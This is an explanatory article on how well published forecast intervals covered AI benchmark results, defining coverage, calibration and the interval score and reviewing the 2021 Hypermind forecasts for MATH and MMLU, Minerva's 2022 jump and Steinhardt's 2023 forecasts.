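# How often AI benchmark results have fallen inside published forecast intervals

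## What does it mean for a forecast interval to cover a benchmark result?

AI benchmark forecasting is the practice of making numerical predictions of how well AI systems will score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. Since 2019, forecasters have published predictions as ranges, or intervals, with a probability attached. For instance, a forecast might give an 80% chance that the best score on some test next June will lie between 40% and 60%. Many of the forecast dates have now passed, so anyone can check whether the scores fell inside the ranges. To interpret how often they did, readers need a few definitions, most of them from statisticians who worked on weather forecasts, and must pay attention to whose intervals they are counting.

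### The tests and the questions

Much of the early forecasting concerned two benchmarks from overlapping teams led by Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of them, MATH, which contains 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them reserved for testing. The problems span seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. In one problem, the solver must find how many different pairs of marbles someone can pick from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. A program checks only the final answer, which here is 7, so good reasoning earns no credit if the answer is wrong.

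The language models of early 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students also had an hour to try 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Extrapolating from the models they had, Hendrycks and his co-authors estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had about 10^11. They concluded that progress would need new algorithms. A forecaster who read the paper that year had good reason to expect slow progress.

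*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine, US history and elementary mathematics. Many of the questions came from practice papers for real examinations. Each has four options, so guessing yields 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other question-answering data, scored 48.9%. People recruited online without special training scored 34.5%. The team estimated expert level at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

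Forecasters usually predict the state of the art on such a test, which is the best score that anyone has credibly reported for any AI system by a given date. The rules of *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, are typical. They are copied from the prediction company Hypermind, which had set them for its own forecasters. The June 2022 result had fallen far outside those forecasters' intervals. The answer for each year is the highest MMLU score achieved by June 30. A score counts only if the developers did not train the model specifically on MMLU data. They must have reported the score but need not have released the model. Settling a question under rules like these on a fixed date is called resolution.

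Under those rules, the record can't fall, so the best score on the day of the forecast is the lowest possible result, and the only uncertainty is how much higher the record will go. A result can land below the interval only if the forecaster expected progress that didn't happen. A new record requires someone to run the test and publish the score. Epoch AI, a research group, says a lab might hold back on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, because a high score could bring it more scrutiny. The tools a model is allowed to use can also change its score by many points. For example, a model that can run code can try a thousand candidate answers to a competition problem instead of solving it by reasoning alone.

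### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

A forecast interval is a range that the forecaster says will contain the result with a stated probability, called the interval's nominal level. The range means very little without that probability. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) gives the example of a forecast that tomorrow's high will be "between 70 and 76 degrees", which might express near certainty in settled weather and even odds in changeable weather. Statisticians write α for one minus the nominal level, so an 80% interval has an α of 0.2.

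Most published intervals are central, meaning the forecaster assigns equal probability to results below and above the interval. A central 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the forecast, leaving a 10% chance of a result below it and 10% above. An interval with 5% below and 15% above also has a nominal level of 80%, but more of its misses should fall above it than below, and a reader who assumed it was central would misinterpret them.

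Coverage is the share of intervals that contained the realized result. It should be close to the nominal level, so 80% intervals should contain the result about 80% of the time. Murphy and Winkler checked this at the National Weather Service office in Denver with four forecasters who averaged 26 years of experience. Two of them gave 50% and 75% intervals for daily high and low temperatures, choosing the width each time, and the share of temperatures inside the intervals was very close to the stated probabilities. The other two had to use ranges exactly 5 or 9 degrees wide and estimate the probability that the temperature would fall inside. Their probabilities were considerably too high. Four forecasters are too few to show how much of the difference was due to the format, but the experiment does show that experts can give well-calibrated intervals under good conditions, which here included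 learning the result the next day. Someone forecasting a benchmark result may wait a year.

Coverage at the nominal level is one part of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004) write in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* that events a calibrated method declares to have probability p occur with relative frequency p. Calibration depends on both the forecasts and the results, whereas sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are, can be measured before any result is in.

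Sharpness matters because wide intervals make good coverage easy to achieve. Accuracy on a test lies between 0% and 100%, so an interval from 0% to 100% covers every result. A forecaster could hit 80% coverage exactly by giving that interval on four questions out of five and a tiny, implausible one on the fifth, and a reader would learn nothing from any of them.

A forecaster who ignores useful information can still achieve the right coverage. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds in which a computer first drew a current state and then drew an outcome near it. An ideal forecaster knew the state each time, while a second forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution in every round. Their 90% intervals covered nearly the same share of outcomes, 90.0% for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the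 other, but the second forecaster's intervals were on average about 40% wider (4.65 units against 3.29). From cases like this, Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) likewise describe choosing the shortest interval as the common prescription when all the candidates are correctly calibrated. When some are miscalibrated, choosing among them requires weighing calibration against length.

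### Where in the forecast the result fell

A count of hits and misses does not show how far a result fell outside an interval, or on which side. Results one point and thirty points above an interval each count as one miss. The percentile of the result, known in statistics as the probability integral transform (PIT), keeps more information. It is the probability that the forecast assigned to outcomes at or below the actual one. If a forecaster assigned a 95% chance to a score of 72 or less, and the score was 72, the percentile is 95. A central 80% interval covers the result exactly when this percentile lies between 10 and 90.

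If a forecaster is calibrated, the percentiles of the results spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many questions. A result's percentile is the probability that the forecast gave to that result or a lower one. If the forecast is right, the result has a p% chance of falling at or below the forecast's p-th percentile. So a tenth of results should fall in the bottom tenth of their forecasts, a tenth in the next, and so on up.

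According to Gneiting and colleagues, when percentiles are not evenly spread, a U-shaped histogram often points to forecasts that are too narrow, a hump in the middle to forecasts that are too wide, and a triangle to a bias in one direction. The table shows the size of the effect for four invented forecasters who each issue 80% intervals, assuming that both the results and the forecasts follow bell curves.

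| Invented forecaster | Results below the interval | Results inside | Results above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Right centre, half the proper spread | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| Right spread, centre one standard deviation too low | 1% | 60% | 39% |
| Right centre, twice the proper spread | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |

The coverage figures of 48% and 60% make both forecasters look overconfident because coverage alone can't distinguish intervals that are too narrow from intervals centred too low. The forecaster with 48% coverage has half the proper spread and needs wider intervals. The forecaster with 60% coverage has a centre that is too low and needs to raise the central estimate. Widening that forecaster's intervals by about 44% would also bring coverage to 80%, but nearly all the remaining misses would still be above the interval. Real forecasters can be both too narrow and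 too low, in which case results cluster at both ends of the forecast distribution, with more at the upper end.

An even spread of percentiles is necessary for good forecasting but does not guarantee it. Gneiting and colleagues borrow an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill in which a master forecaster hands each day's task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's distributions are too wide. The pooled percentiles look evenly spread and the 90% intervals cover 89.5% of outcomes, although no individual forecast is right. Similarly, a forecaster who is always too low on mathematics benchmarks and always too high on software benchmarks could look well calibrated overall.

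Many forecasters publish only a median and the two ends of an interval. If those ends are the 10th and 90th percentiles, readers can tell only whether a result fell below the 10th percentile, between the 10th and 50th, between the 50th and 90th, or above the 90th. Results on different benchmarks in the same year are also not independent, because a good year for AI tends to raise many scores at once. Five results in the upper tail may therefore reflect one surprise rather than five, which matters a great deal when few forecasts have resolved.

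### The interval score

The exchange rate between width and misses comes from a formula that the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, write it as a penalty, so lower is better. For an interval from l to u and a result y:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

When the interval covers the result, the distance between them is zero. For an 80% interval, 2/α is 10, so each point by which the result misses the interval adds the same penalty as ten points of width. For a 90% interval, each point adds the same penalty as twenty points of width, because a 90% interval should miss less often.

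In an invented example, an 80% interval runs from 40 to 60 and the result is 72. The width is 20 and the result lies 12 points above the upper end, so the score is 20 + 10 × 12 = 140. An interval of 30 to 80 would have covered the result and scored 50, its width. Even an interval of 0 to 100, which would tell the reader nothing, would have scored 100, better than the narrow interval. If the result had been 55, the narrow interval would have scored 20 and beaten the 30 to 80 interval, which would still have scored 50. On the high side, these two intervals score the same when the result is 63, three points above the narrow interval's upper end.

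This score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the upper end of an 80% interval by one point. The extra width worsens the score by one point whatever the result. It also improves the score by ten points if the result is above the interval. Raising the upper end therefore helps on average only while the chance of a result above it exceeds one in ten. That chance is exactly one in ten at the upper end of a central 80% interval, so the forecaster does best to stop there. The same argument applies to the lower end.

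Brehmer and Gneiting proved that Winkler's rule is, up to rescaling, the only proper rule for central intervals that treats misses above and below alike and gives the same score when the interval and the result shift by the same amount. They also proved that, for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice, no score can reliably reward forecasters for honestly reporting the shortest interval with a given probability. This is one more reason to ask for central intervals.

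The interval score is measured in the benchmark's own units, and a point can represent different amounts of progress at different places on the scale. For example, going from 85% to 95% on an exam may take as much progress as going from 40% to 70%. If one forecast is in percentage points and another in minutes, averaging their scores lets the larger numbers dominate. Coverage and percentiles avoid these problems because they stay the same under any change of scale that preserves order. The interval score is therefore suited to comparing forecasters on one benchmark, while coverage is better for comparisons across several.

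### Whose coverage?

People use "coverage" for three quantities that can differ wildly on the same data.

The nominal level of an interval is the share of one forecaster's intervals that should contain the result over many forecasts. If a forecaster publishes 80% intervals on fifty questions, about forty should contain the answer. The Denver experiment and the simulations with 10,000 rounds both measured this share.

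When many forecasters answer one question, the share whose intervals contain the result mostly reflects how much they agreed with each other and whether the result fell where they agreed, so it is not comparable to the nominal level. Epoch AI reports that for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88% and the result was 81%. One could count how many of the individual intervals contained 81%, but the count would still rest on one result. If a hundred forecasters share the same information, reason perfectly and therefore publish the same 80% interval, all of them cover the result on four questions out of five and none do on the fifth. The share is never 80%, although every forecaster is calibrated. Averaged over many questions, the share becomes informative because it is then the average of the forecasters' own coverage rates.

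A crowd forecast combines many people's forecasts into a single distribution, so each question has one crowd interval, which either covers the result or misses it. The crowd's coverage can differ greatly from that of the individual forecasters. As an extreme example, suppose half the forecasters give 80% intervals of 30 to 40, the other half give 60 to 70, and the result is 50. Every individual interval misses, but if the distributions are pooled with equal weight, the central 80% interval runs from a little above 30 to a little below 70 and covers the result. Pooling this way widens the interval when forecasters disagree. Taking the median of their lower ends and the median of their upper ends widens it much less, so two organizations could publish different crowd intervals from the same answers.

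The date of a crowd forecast matters as much as how it was produced. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters for the record by the start of 2025 on a test where models had scored under 7% in early 2021. The question page lists a community forecast of 0.95 and a result of 0.948. However, the question opened in December 2021 and stayed open until it resolved on January 1, 2025, and the 0.95 presumably dates from the end, when forecasters could infer most of the answer from published papers. To find out what the crowd expected in December 2021, one needs its distribution from that month.

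## How did the forecasts commissioned in 2021 fare in June 2022?

The crowd's early forecasts survive for one contest, which opened in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who helped create MATH, commissioned it from Hypermind, whose rules Metaculus later copied for its MMLU question. The first forecasts resolved on June 30, 2022. Two of the four benchmark results were inside the crowd's 90% intervals and two were above them. The MATH result was far above its interval because of a model that Google announced that same day.

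### The contest and its results

Forecasters predicted the state of the art on four benchmarks for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, they forecast Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a model can classify small images that have been altered to fool it. Steinhardt counted robustness to such alterations as a safety property and the other three benchmarks as measures of capability.

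Hypermind ran the contest under the name Arising Intelligence, with two further questions about how much computing power countries and organizations would use. Each of the six questions had a $5,000 prize pool spread over its four dates. Forecasters entered probability distributions, and Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, so they had a reason to state what they believed. Eli Lifland, who took part, complained that competing for a fixed pool discouraged forecasters from explaining their reasoning, and that the question pages had very little discussion.

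When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The crowd's central forecasts were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt wrote in August 2021 that the 2025 figure was a big update for him, and that he was not sure his own range would have reached 50%. He assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, but was very curious how they had arrived at their numbers. Lifland thought the crowd was too optimistic about both MATH and MMLU, and that Steinhardt was deferring too much to a crowd that anyone could join.

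The table compares the crowd's central forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Central forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | Position relative to the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points | Above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points | Above |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points | Inside |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points | Inside |

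The 90% intervals therefore contained half of the results. In Steinhardt's charts of the forecast distributions, the MATH and MMLU results lie far out in the upper tails. The other two results were also some way from the centre, but the crowd had given those scores a non-negligible probability.

The misses look even larger compared with the gains the crowd expected. The MMLU record was 49.8% when Lifland made his forecasts in 2021. The crowd expected it to rise by about 7 points, and it rose by about 18. On MATH, the crowd expected a gain of about 6 points, and the actual gain was 43.

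Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which the forecasters overestimated progress. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties lagged behind. A shortfall of 3.8 points on one image benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it does show that the forecasters did not underestimate progress on every benchmark.

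### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The new MATH record belonged to Minerva, a language model that Google built by further training its general-purpose model PaLM on mathematical text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Minerva, reports that PaLM itself scored only 8.8% on MATH's competition problems.

According to *Minerva*, the announcement on Google's research blog (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2022), Google's team trained PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematical expressions. Programs that clean up text for training often strip the formatting out of formulas, which can destroy their meaning, as when "x²" becomes "x2". The team kept the formatting, so the model learned from formulas in standard notation. After this training, the model scored 33.6%.

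Before each new problem, the researchers also showed the model several problems with worked solutions. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, led the model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering.

The last part of the gain came from majority voting. A language model can produce different solutions to the same problem each time it is sampled, so Google's team sampled many and took the most common final answer. Voting helps when correct solutions reach the same answer and incorrect ones reach many different answers. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 40 of 100 attempts, and no wrong answer turns up more than 10 times. The vote is then correct even though most attempts fail. For Minerva, voting raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%.

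Minerva used no calculator and ran no code, so outside tools could not explain the result. It sometimes reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which MATH's automatic marking cannot detect. Dyer and Gur-Ari report that this happened less than 8% of the time for a smaller version of the model, too rarely to explain much of the jump.

The forecast would still have failed without voting. Minerva scored 33.6% without it, above the crowd's central forecast for June 2024. With voting, its score was within two points of the central forecast for June 2025. Two days after publication, Wu (2022), one of the model's developers, announced the result in *Minerva*, a thread on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, and noted that forecasters had predicted such a score for 2025.

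### One day's difference

Google announced Minerva on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. According to Dyer and Gur-Ari, the best published score before Minerva was 6.9%, the same as the record when the contest opened.

If the question had resolved on June 29, the crowd's central forecast would have been 5.8 points too high instead of 37.6 points too low. The result would have been 6.9%, the lowest possible score because the record cannot fall. The crowd's central 90% interval might have been entirely above that result, since it would have included 6.9% only if the crowd had given at least a 5% chance to a score that low.

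The crowd would still have underestimated how fast MATH scores could rise if Google had waited until July 1 to publish its result. The June 2022 forecast would have been roughly right, but the 2021 forecast for June 2023 would have been far too low, because its centre was 21% and the record would have been at least 50.3% for the whole year.

The MMLU forecast would have missed even without Minerva. The contest used a score of 67.5% on all 57 subjects, while Google reported Minerva's score only on MMLU's questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where the model raised the published record from 55% to 75%.

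### What forecasters could have known in 2021

In the paper that introduced MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues had already used some of Minerva's methods. They assembled 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises and solutions and trained models on them. A model with 0.1 billion parameters that had this training did about as well as a model 130 times larger that did not. However, the largest model they trained this way had only 1.5 billion parameters, because the interface through which they used GPT-3 did not allow such training. That model set the 6.9% record. Minerva had 540 billion parameters and was trained on a lot of mathematics, and no result in the paper indicated how such a model would score.

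In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues found that having their models write out a solution before giving the answer lowered accuracy. A forecaster who relied on this result would have dismissed one of the techniques that Minerva used a year later. The 2021 models did better when given partial solutions written by people, which suggests that they could follow good steps but not yet produce them.

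Lifland later reviewed his mistakes in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and he had paid too little attention to how quickly scores had risen on earlier language benchmarks. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, about a year and a half after its release.

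The AI researcher Owain Evans made a similar point in response to the results. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, a gain close to the one on MATH. Evans argued that forecasters should have had wide distributions because researchers had tried so few models and methods on MATH. He thought they should have given even a score of 80% by June 2022 more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight. A single benchmark remembered for its fast progress is also a poor base rate. A proper one would need the first-year gains on every benchmark of the period, including those where scores did not improve. Lifland had not seen a thorough analysis of that kind.

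### Did the platform make the intervals too narrow?

Hypermind's entry form limited how spread out a forecast could be, as measured by its standard deviation. If many forecasters wanted wider distributions than the form allowed, the crowd's intervals were too narrow to reflect their uncertainty, and the limit caused some of the poor coverage.

Lifland raised this problem before any results were in. When he published his forecasts in 2021, he advised readers to look mostly at the medians because, without the limits on width, he would have made all the distributions substantially wider. The limits varied from question to question and seemed arbitrary to him, and he thought it was a waste to run a contest with prize money and not learn how long people's tails were. Another participant, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), also recalled that the cap had severely constrained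 some predictions. The same participant remembered that Hypermind displayed the current score beside each question, which may have pulled less informed forecasters towards low numbers.

After the results came out, Lifland assessed the effect of the cap on forecast width for each benchmark. On MATH, he had not used the full width available for June 2022. He would probably have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several curves into one forecast, as Metaculus allows, but he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU, the cap had bothered him at the time, and he wrote in his notes on that forecast, "Why is the max SD so low???" He gave a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if he could have chosen any width, and thought the same might be true of the crowd's interval.

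A rough calculation supports this division. Suppose each crowd forecast was a bell curve around the published central value. For the MMLU result to fall inside a central 90% interval, the curve would have needed a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, which is reasonable for a forecast that expected a 7-point gain. The MATH result would have required a standard deviation of about 23 points. A bell curve that wide around 12.7% puts about 40% of its probability on scores below the existing record, which were impossible, and much of that on scores below zero.

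The forecast for MATH needed to be lopsided. For example, a hypothetical forecaster could put 85% of the probability close to 12% and spread the other 15% evenly between 20% and 80%, to allow for a breakthrough. The median would be about 12%, but the 95th percentile would be 60%, so the 90% interval would contain Minerva's score. Hypermind's form made such a forecast hard to enter, but by his own account Lifland would not have entered one with a tail that long anyway.

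The forecaster's record elsewhere also suggests that the software was not the only problem. On Metaculus, where he could build distributions from several components, outcomes fell in the most surprising 5% of his forecasts more than 5% of the time. He concluded that his tails were too short on average. Those forecasts covered many subjects, but they show that an experienced forecaster can be overconfident about numbers without a cap.

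The cap can't explain the MATH miss. It may well explain the MMLU miss, though Lifland thought it more likely than not that his interval would have missed anyway.

### Better-paid forecasters without a cap

Hypermind's crowd might also have been careless or unskilled, a possibility Steinhardt took seriously. Few people would do days of research for the prizes on offer. About 60 to 70 people forecast each benchmark, so the average payout was around $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each date. The payout for June 2022 was probably smaller, because Hypermind set aside only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 for that year. If the six questions shared it equally, a typical forecaster stood to earn less than $10 for a June 2022 benchmark forecast.

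Lifland finished 70th out of 146 forecasters in the 2022 round despite missing badly on two questions, so presumably most of the others missed them too.

A separate forecast is a better test of whether money and skill would have helped. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record, to predict the MATH score in 2026. He chose them partly for their particular interest in AI. They used Elicit, a tool that didn't restrict the shape or width of their distribution. Minerva scored 50.3% in the middle of 2022, which was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Samotsvety had therefore given about a 25% chance to a higher score by 2026.

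The June 2022 score of 50.3% was at the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. A central 80% interval would contain it, but the forecast still had years to run. Because the record can only rise, Samotsvety would have had to give a score that high by June 2022 at most about a one-in-four chance, and surely much less. The best MATH score had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to Barnett's Metaculus question, so the 2026 result was bound to land much higher in Samotsvety's distribution.

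Samotsvety had a strong forecasting record for the time. Samotsvety (2022), its own account of that record, reports that the group finished first in the 2020 and 2021 seasons of Foretell, a forecasting tournament later renamed INFER. Its relative score in 2021 was −2.43, compared with −1.039 for the next best team and 0.064 for the tournament's professional forecasters (lower is better). It is therefore hard to blame the forecasts' errors simply on Steinhardt's choice of forecasters.

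Samotsvety's forecast is not fully independent of Lifland's, however. The group lists him as a member, and he was on its three-person team in the tournament. He may not have worked on the MATH forecast, but people who discuss forecasts with each other tend to share assumptions. Hypermind's crowd, Lifland and Samotsvety all expected slow progress on MATH, but it would be a mistake to count them as three separate failures, because they were judging the same benchmark from the same few published results.

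Steinhardt thought progress was surprising even after allowing for the weaknesses of the contest. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt 2022), the abstract of a talk to a workshop on mathematical reasoning, describes progress on MATH as much faster than predicted. The evidence for MATH supports him, since forecasts made without the cap and for higher pay still did not predict Minerva's result. Nobody ran a similar check for MMLU.

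### Would machine learning researchers have done worse?

Steinhardt also argued that the median machine learning researcher would probably have been even further from the results than Hypermind's crowd. If so, the crowd deserves some credit, even though its forecasts were also off.

His main evidence was his own reaction in 2021. He had thought the crowd's MATH forecasts were aggressive, but they turned out not to be aggressive enough. He also believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and some of his students told him he expected much faster progress. If his expectations were too low and the median researcher's were lower still, the median researcher would have done worse than the crowd. He also recalled that when MATH was released, at least one person told his group the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

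Steinhardt admitted that no researcher had registered a forecast that could settle the question. He had not written down his own interval for June 2022 either. The argument rests on one person's recorded surprise, his impression of where he stood among his colleagues, and a remark from someone who disliked the benchmark. He had also helped build MATH to be difficult, so his expectations may not have been typical.

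Some written evidence supports him. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Steinhardt, wrote in 2021 that bigger versions of existing models would not solve MATH in the foreseeable future if trends continued. They estimated that reaching 40% would take 10^35 parameters, but Minerva passed 40% with fewer than 10^12. However, their statement was conditional, and Minerva's extra training and voting arguably count as the new methods they had called for. They did not say when they expected such methods or how likely it was that someone would find them, so their paper cannot be scored as a forecast.

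Dyer and Gur-Ari likewise wrote that many people believed quantitative reasoning would require significant advances in model design, access to external tools, or a deeper change of approach. This fits Steinhardt's description of the field as pessimistic. But researchers announcing a success have an incentive to stress how unlikely it had seemed, and the belief they describe is not about timing.

Steinhardt invited researchers who wanted to defend their reputation to register forecasts for the following year. Researchers who made formal predictions in 2022 did fairly well, and better than generalist forecasters. A year later, Steinhardt had changed his mind and thought that experts could forecast accurately with a little training and the right incentives. He explained in *AI forecasting two years in* that the expert "forecasts" he had in mind in 2022 came from informal hallway conversations.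 However, researchers who choose to register a forecast may also be the ones most likely to be right.

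## Did forecasters set better intervals after the first miss?

Steinhardt ended *AI forecasting one year in* hoping that a year of practice would mean fewer surprises in 2023, and for some forecasters it did. His own intervals for June 30, 2023 and those of the Metaculus crowd comfortably contained the results on both MATH and MMLU. The Hypermind crowd's intervals contained the MATH result but missed the MMLU result for the second year running.

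### Three forecasts for June 2023

Steinhardt registered his forecasts on July 17, 2022, after a one-hour exercise with his research group. They listed considerations, looked up figures, wrote down first guesses, discussed them and revised. He also recorded the Metaculus and Hypermind crowd forecasts at the time. Hypermind's forecasters could revise theirs until August 14.

| Forecast | MATH median | MATH range | MMLU median | MMLU range |
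|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 55% to 90% (80% interval) | 82% | 77% to 89% (50% interval) |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | 75th percentile at 83% | Close to Steinhardt's | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% in July | Included the result in August | 72.5% in July | Far below the result in August |
| Result | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had been slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd expected slightly faster progress, and he judged its forecasts a little better than his own because his larger error was the underestimate on MMLU. That ranking means little because the forecasts were so similar and covered only two questions.

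The two forecasts were not independent either. Steinhardt's first median for MATH was 71%, and he raised it to 73% after seeing the crowd's forecast of 74%. This made his forecast slightly less accurate, since the result would have fallen at about the 47th percentile of his first version.

Later information did not always help the Metaculus crowd. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* lists a later forecast for June 2023 with a middle half of 70.7% to 79.5%, and the result was just below that range. The middle half of the later MMLU forecast, 85.6% to 87.9%, did contain the result, but forecasters had probably seen the winning score by then.

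Steinhardt charted Hypermind's August distributions but didn't list their percentiles. He thought Hypermind had beaten him on MATH, because its distribution was narrower than his and still contained the result. The MMLU result fell far outside Hypermind's distribution. Hypermind's July median implied a gain of 5 points over the record of 67.5%, but the record rose by 18.9 points. A year earlier, Hypermind's forecasters had expected a gain of about 7 points, and the actual gain was about 18.

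The second MMLU miss is harder to excuse than the first, because a model that combined the strengths of two existing ones would already have beaten Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5%. Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, held the record at 67.5% but scored only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. Minerva scored 75.0% on those subjects. A model that matched Minerva on them and Chinchilla on the rest would gain 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, over the record and reach 74.2%. Steinhardt published this calculation in July and said that 72.5% looked too low to him. Hypermind's forecasters had four more weeks to act on it. By October, Google's Flan-PaLM had scored 75.2%.

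One participant wondered whether the crowd forecast still included entries from 2021 that nobody had updated, in which case part of the miss came from how the forecasts were aggregated. The same participant had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it. Another reader thought people with inside knowledge should be encouraged to use it, and a third replied that this would betray whoever had confided in them. If such people had taken part, the crowd's interval might have contained the result, but that would have shown little about anyone's ability to forecast.

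### How Steinhardt reached his numbers

Steinhardt approached MATH from several directions. He began with ways to improve on Minerva and guessed how many points each might add.

The largest possible gain was from replacing majority voting. For a smaller version of Minerva, at least 68% of problems had a correct, properly reasoned solution among 256 attempts, but voting picked the right answer about 25 percentage points less often. A better way of choosing among the attempts could recover some of that difference, and Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8 points. He also considered more mathematical training data, better chain-of-thought prompting, a larger model, and a model trained on more data for its size. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla had shown that PaLM, the model underlying Minerva, had been trained on too little text for its size.

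He didn't expect all of the gains to happen, so he forecast less than their sum. If a large organization made a serious attempt at MATH, he expected a gain of 21 points, with a 25% chance of less than 14 and a 20% chance of more than 28. This put the median at 71%.

He then looked at the trend in the record score, which had risen by roughly 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would reach 85.1% by June 2023 at that pace. But scores on other benchmarks had often risen quickly at first and then slowed, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which again gave 71%. This agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to, because he chose 60% partly because he thought many easy improvements remained, which was also the basis of his first estimate.

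He based the lower end of the forecast on the chance that nobody would make significant progress. Since the start of 2019, labs had released six language models that set broad records, about 1.7 a year. If such releases arrive at random at a steady rate, the probability of a year with none is e^−1.7, or 18%. For papers aimed at mathematics, he guessed 1.1 a year, which gives 33%. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of a year with neither. But a slow year for language models would probably be a slow year for mathematics papers as well, and a lab might build a stronger model without testing it on MATH, so he settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress.

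For MMLU, he relied more on the trend. He treated the record as already 74.2%, the score from combining Chinchilla and Minerva. He thought easy improvements might bring it to 79.2%. The historical pace of about 1.2 points a month, reduced by a quarter, would instead bring it to 85%. After allowing for an 18% chance that no new record-setting language model would appear, he set his median forecast at 82%.

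Steinhardt also wrote that he had underestimated progress before and should perhaps adjust upwards. But his intervals were wide mostly because he gave substantial probability both to a year of no progress and to one in which progress barely slowed.

### Was he right for the right reasons?

The MATH record came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), which used a version of GPT-4 further trained on mathematics. Steinhardt went back to his list and estimated where the gain had come from.

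| Source of improvement | Points he expected in 2022 | Points he credited in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better selection than majority voting | 8 easily, up to 25 | None (about 10 under looser rules) |
| More mathematical training data | About 5 | −1 |
| Better chain-of-thought reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Enough training data for the model's size | 4, if someone paid for it | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2, if someone built it | 5, plus 2 for the additional data |

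The credited gains add up to 18 points, close to the actual 19.3. Most of the improvements on his list happened, although he had expected only some of them to. His total was good partly because his errors cancelled out. He had underestimated how much a larger model would contribute, and he had expected more mathematical data, but Lightman's team used only 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of it, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. He had not considered that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respect.

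The 8 points for chain-of-thought reasoning are the entry with the weakest support. Lightman's team had the model write solutions to MATH's training problems, kept those with the correct final answer, and trained the model on them, intending only to teach it to put each step on a new line. Steinhardt suspected that this also made the model more accurate, because other researchers had used a similar technique to raise a score on GSM8K, a test of easier word problems, from 74% to 82%. His guess was reasonable, but nobody had measured the effect on MATH. OpenAI had also disclosed too little about GPT-4's training for anyone to check the other entries properly.

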